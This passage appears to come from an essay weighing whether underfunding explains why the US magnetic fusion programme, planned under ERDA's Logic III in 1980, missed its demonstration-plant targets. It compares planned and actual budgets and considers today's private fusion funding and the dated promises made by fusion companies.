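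Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the plan, reports in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that Congress wrote the plan into a 1980 law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but nobody ever implemented it. The energy crisis was ending, budgets shrank, and the country built no major new machine in the sequence after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. For 1995, Logic III called for $1,041 million in 1978 dollars. The actual budget was $365 million in 1995 dollars, less than a fifth of the planned amount after adjusting for inflation.

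The plan's main achievement is that anyone can make this comparison. The absence of a demonstration plant in 1998 is weak evidence against magnetic fusion, because the forecast for that date depended on funding that Congress didn't provide. The research still made progress with the money it received. By the mid-1990s the American and European tokamaks had each produced over 10 million watts of fusion power, and the largest machines came close to releasing as much energy as it took to heat their fuel.

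People have also used the plan to claim more than it supports. Slashdot's *Can Nuclear Fusion Put the Brakes on Climate Change?* quotes the physicist Steven Cowley telling *The New Yorker* that the United States had spent close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there". He was right that funding was low, but ERDA wrote only that a practical system "might never" result from the lowest level of effort. Nobody funded the higher levels, so their dates remain untested forecasts by people who wanted the money. The shortfall can therefore excuse the missed date without showing that Logic III would have worked.

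There were good reasons at the time to doubt that it would. In GAO's *Fusion*, a 1979 report, government auditors warned that earlier predictions had been too optimistic and that it was premature to assume researchers had found all the problems. Dean himself mentions that many scientists criticised the tokamak's complexity and likely cost, and that a revolt among them in the early 1990s further slowed the American tokamak effort. So part of the low dose did result from doubts about the leading design. An essay in Inference finds no simple explanation for the delay and cites both difficult physics and the lack of an urgent need for fusion.

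The total spent is also larger than the phrase "never tried" suggests. The *New Yorker* passage puts spending at about $1 billion a year in 2021 dollars, or $45 billion over 45 years, while Logic III would have cost about $65 billion. The $45 billion is probably too high, because the budgets of the late 1990s were worth less than half a billion a year, but the country may well have spent about half of the planned total. Spread over 45 years, the money kept laboratories running but didn't pay for the next large machine. Defenders of fusion are right that this is a much weaker test than spending the same sum on schedule.

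Meanwhile, the target date moved. The American Institute of Physics reported that in 1995 a presidential review panel considered it reasonable to expect a demonstration reactor by about 2025 if the necessary funds were available. If the funding never arrives, such a forecast can't turn out wrong, and each new forecast can include the same condition.

Private investors are now supplying a much larger dose of funding. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) reports that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, although no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility uses. The money is spread over companies with different designs, so it doesn't fund the programme ERDA described. But some of these companies have promised results by specific dates. Helion Energy plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, according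 to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). If Helion misses that date, its investors can check whether it got the money it planned to spend before they accept a shortage of funds as the reason.
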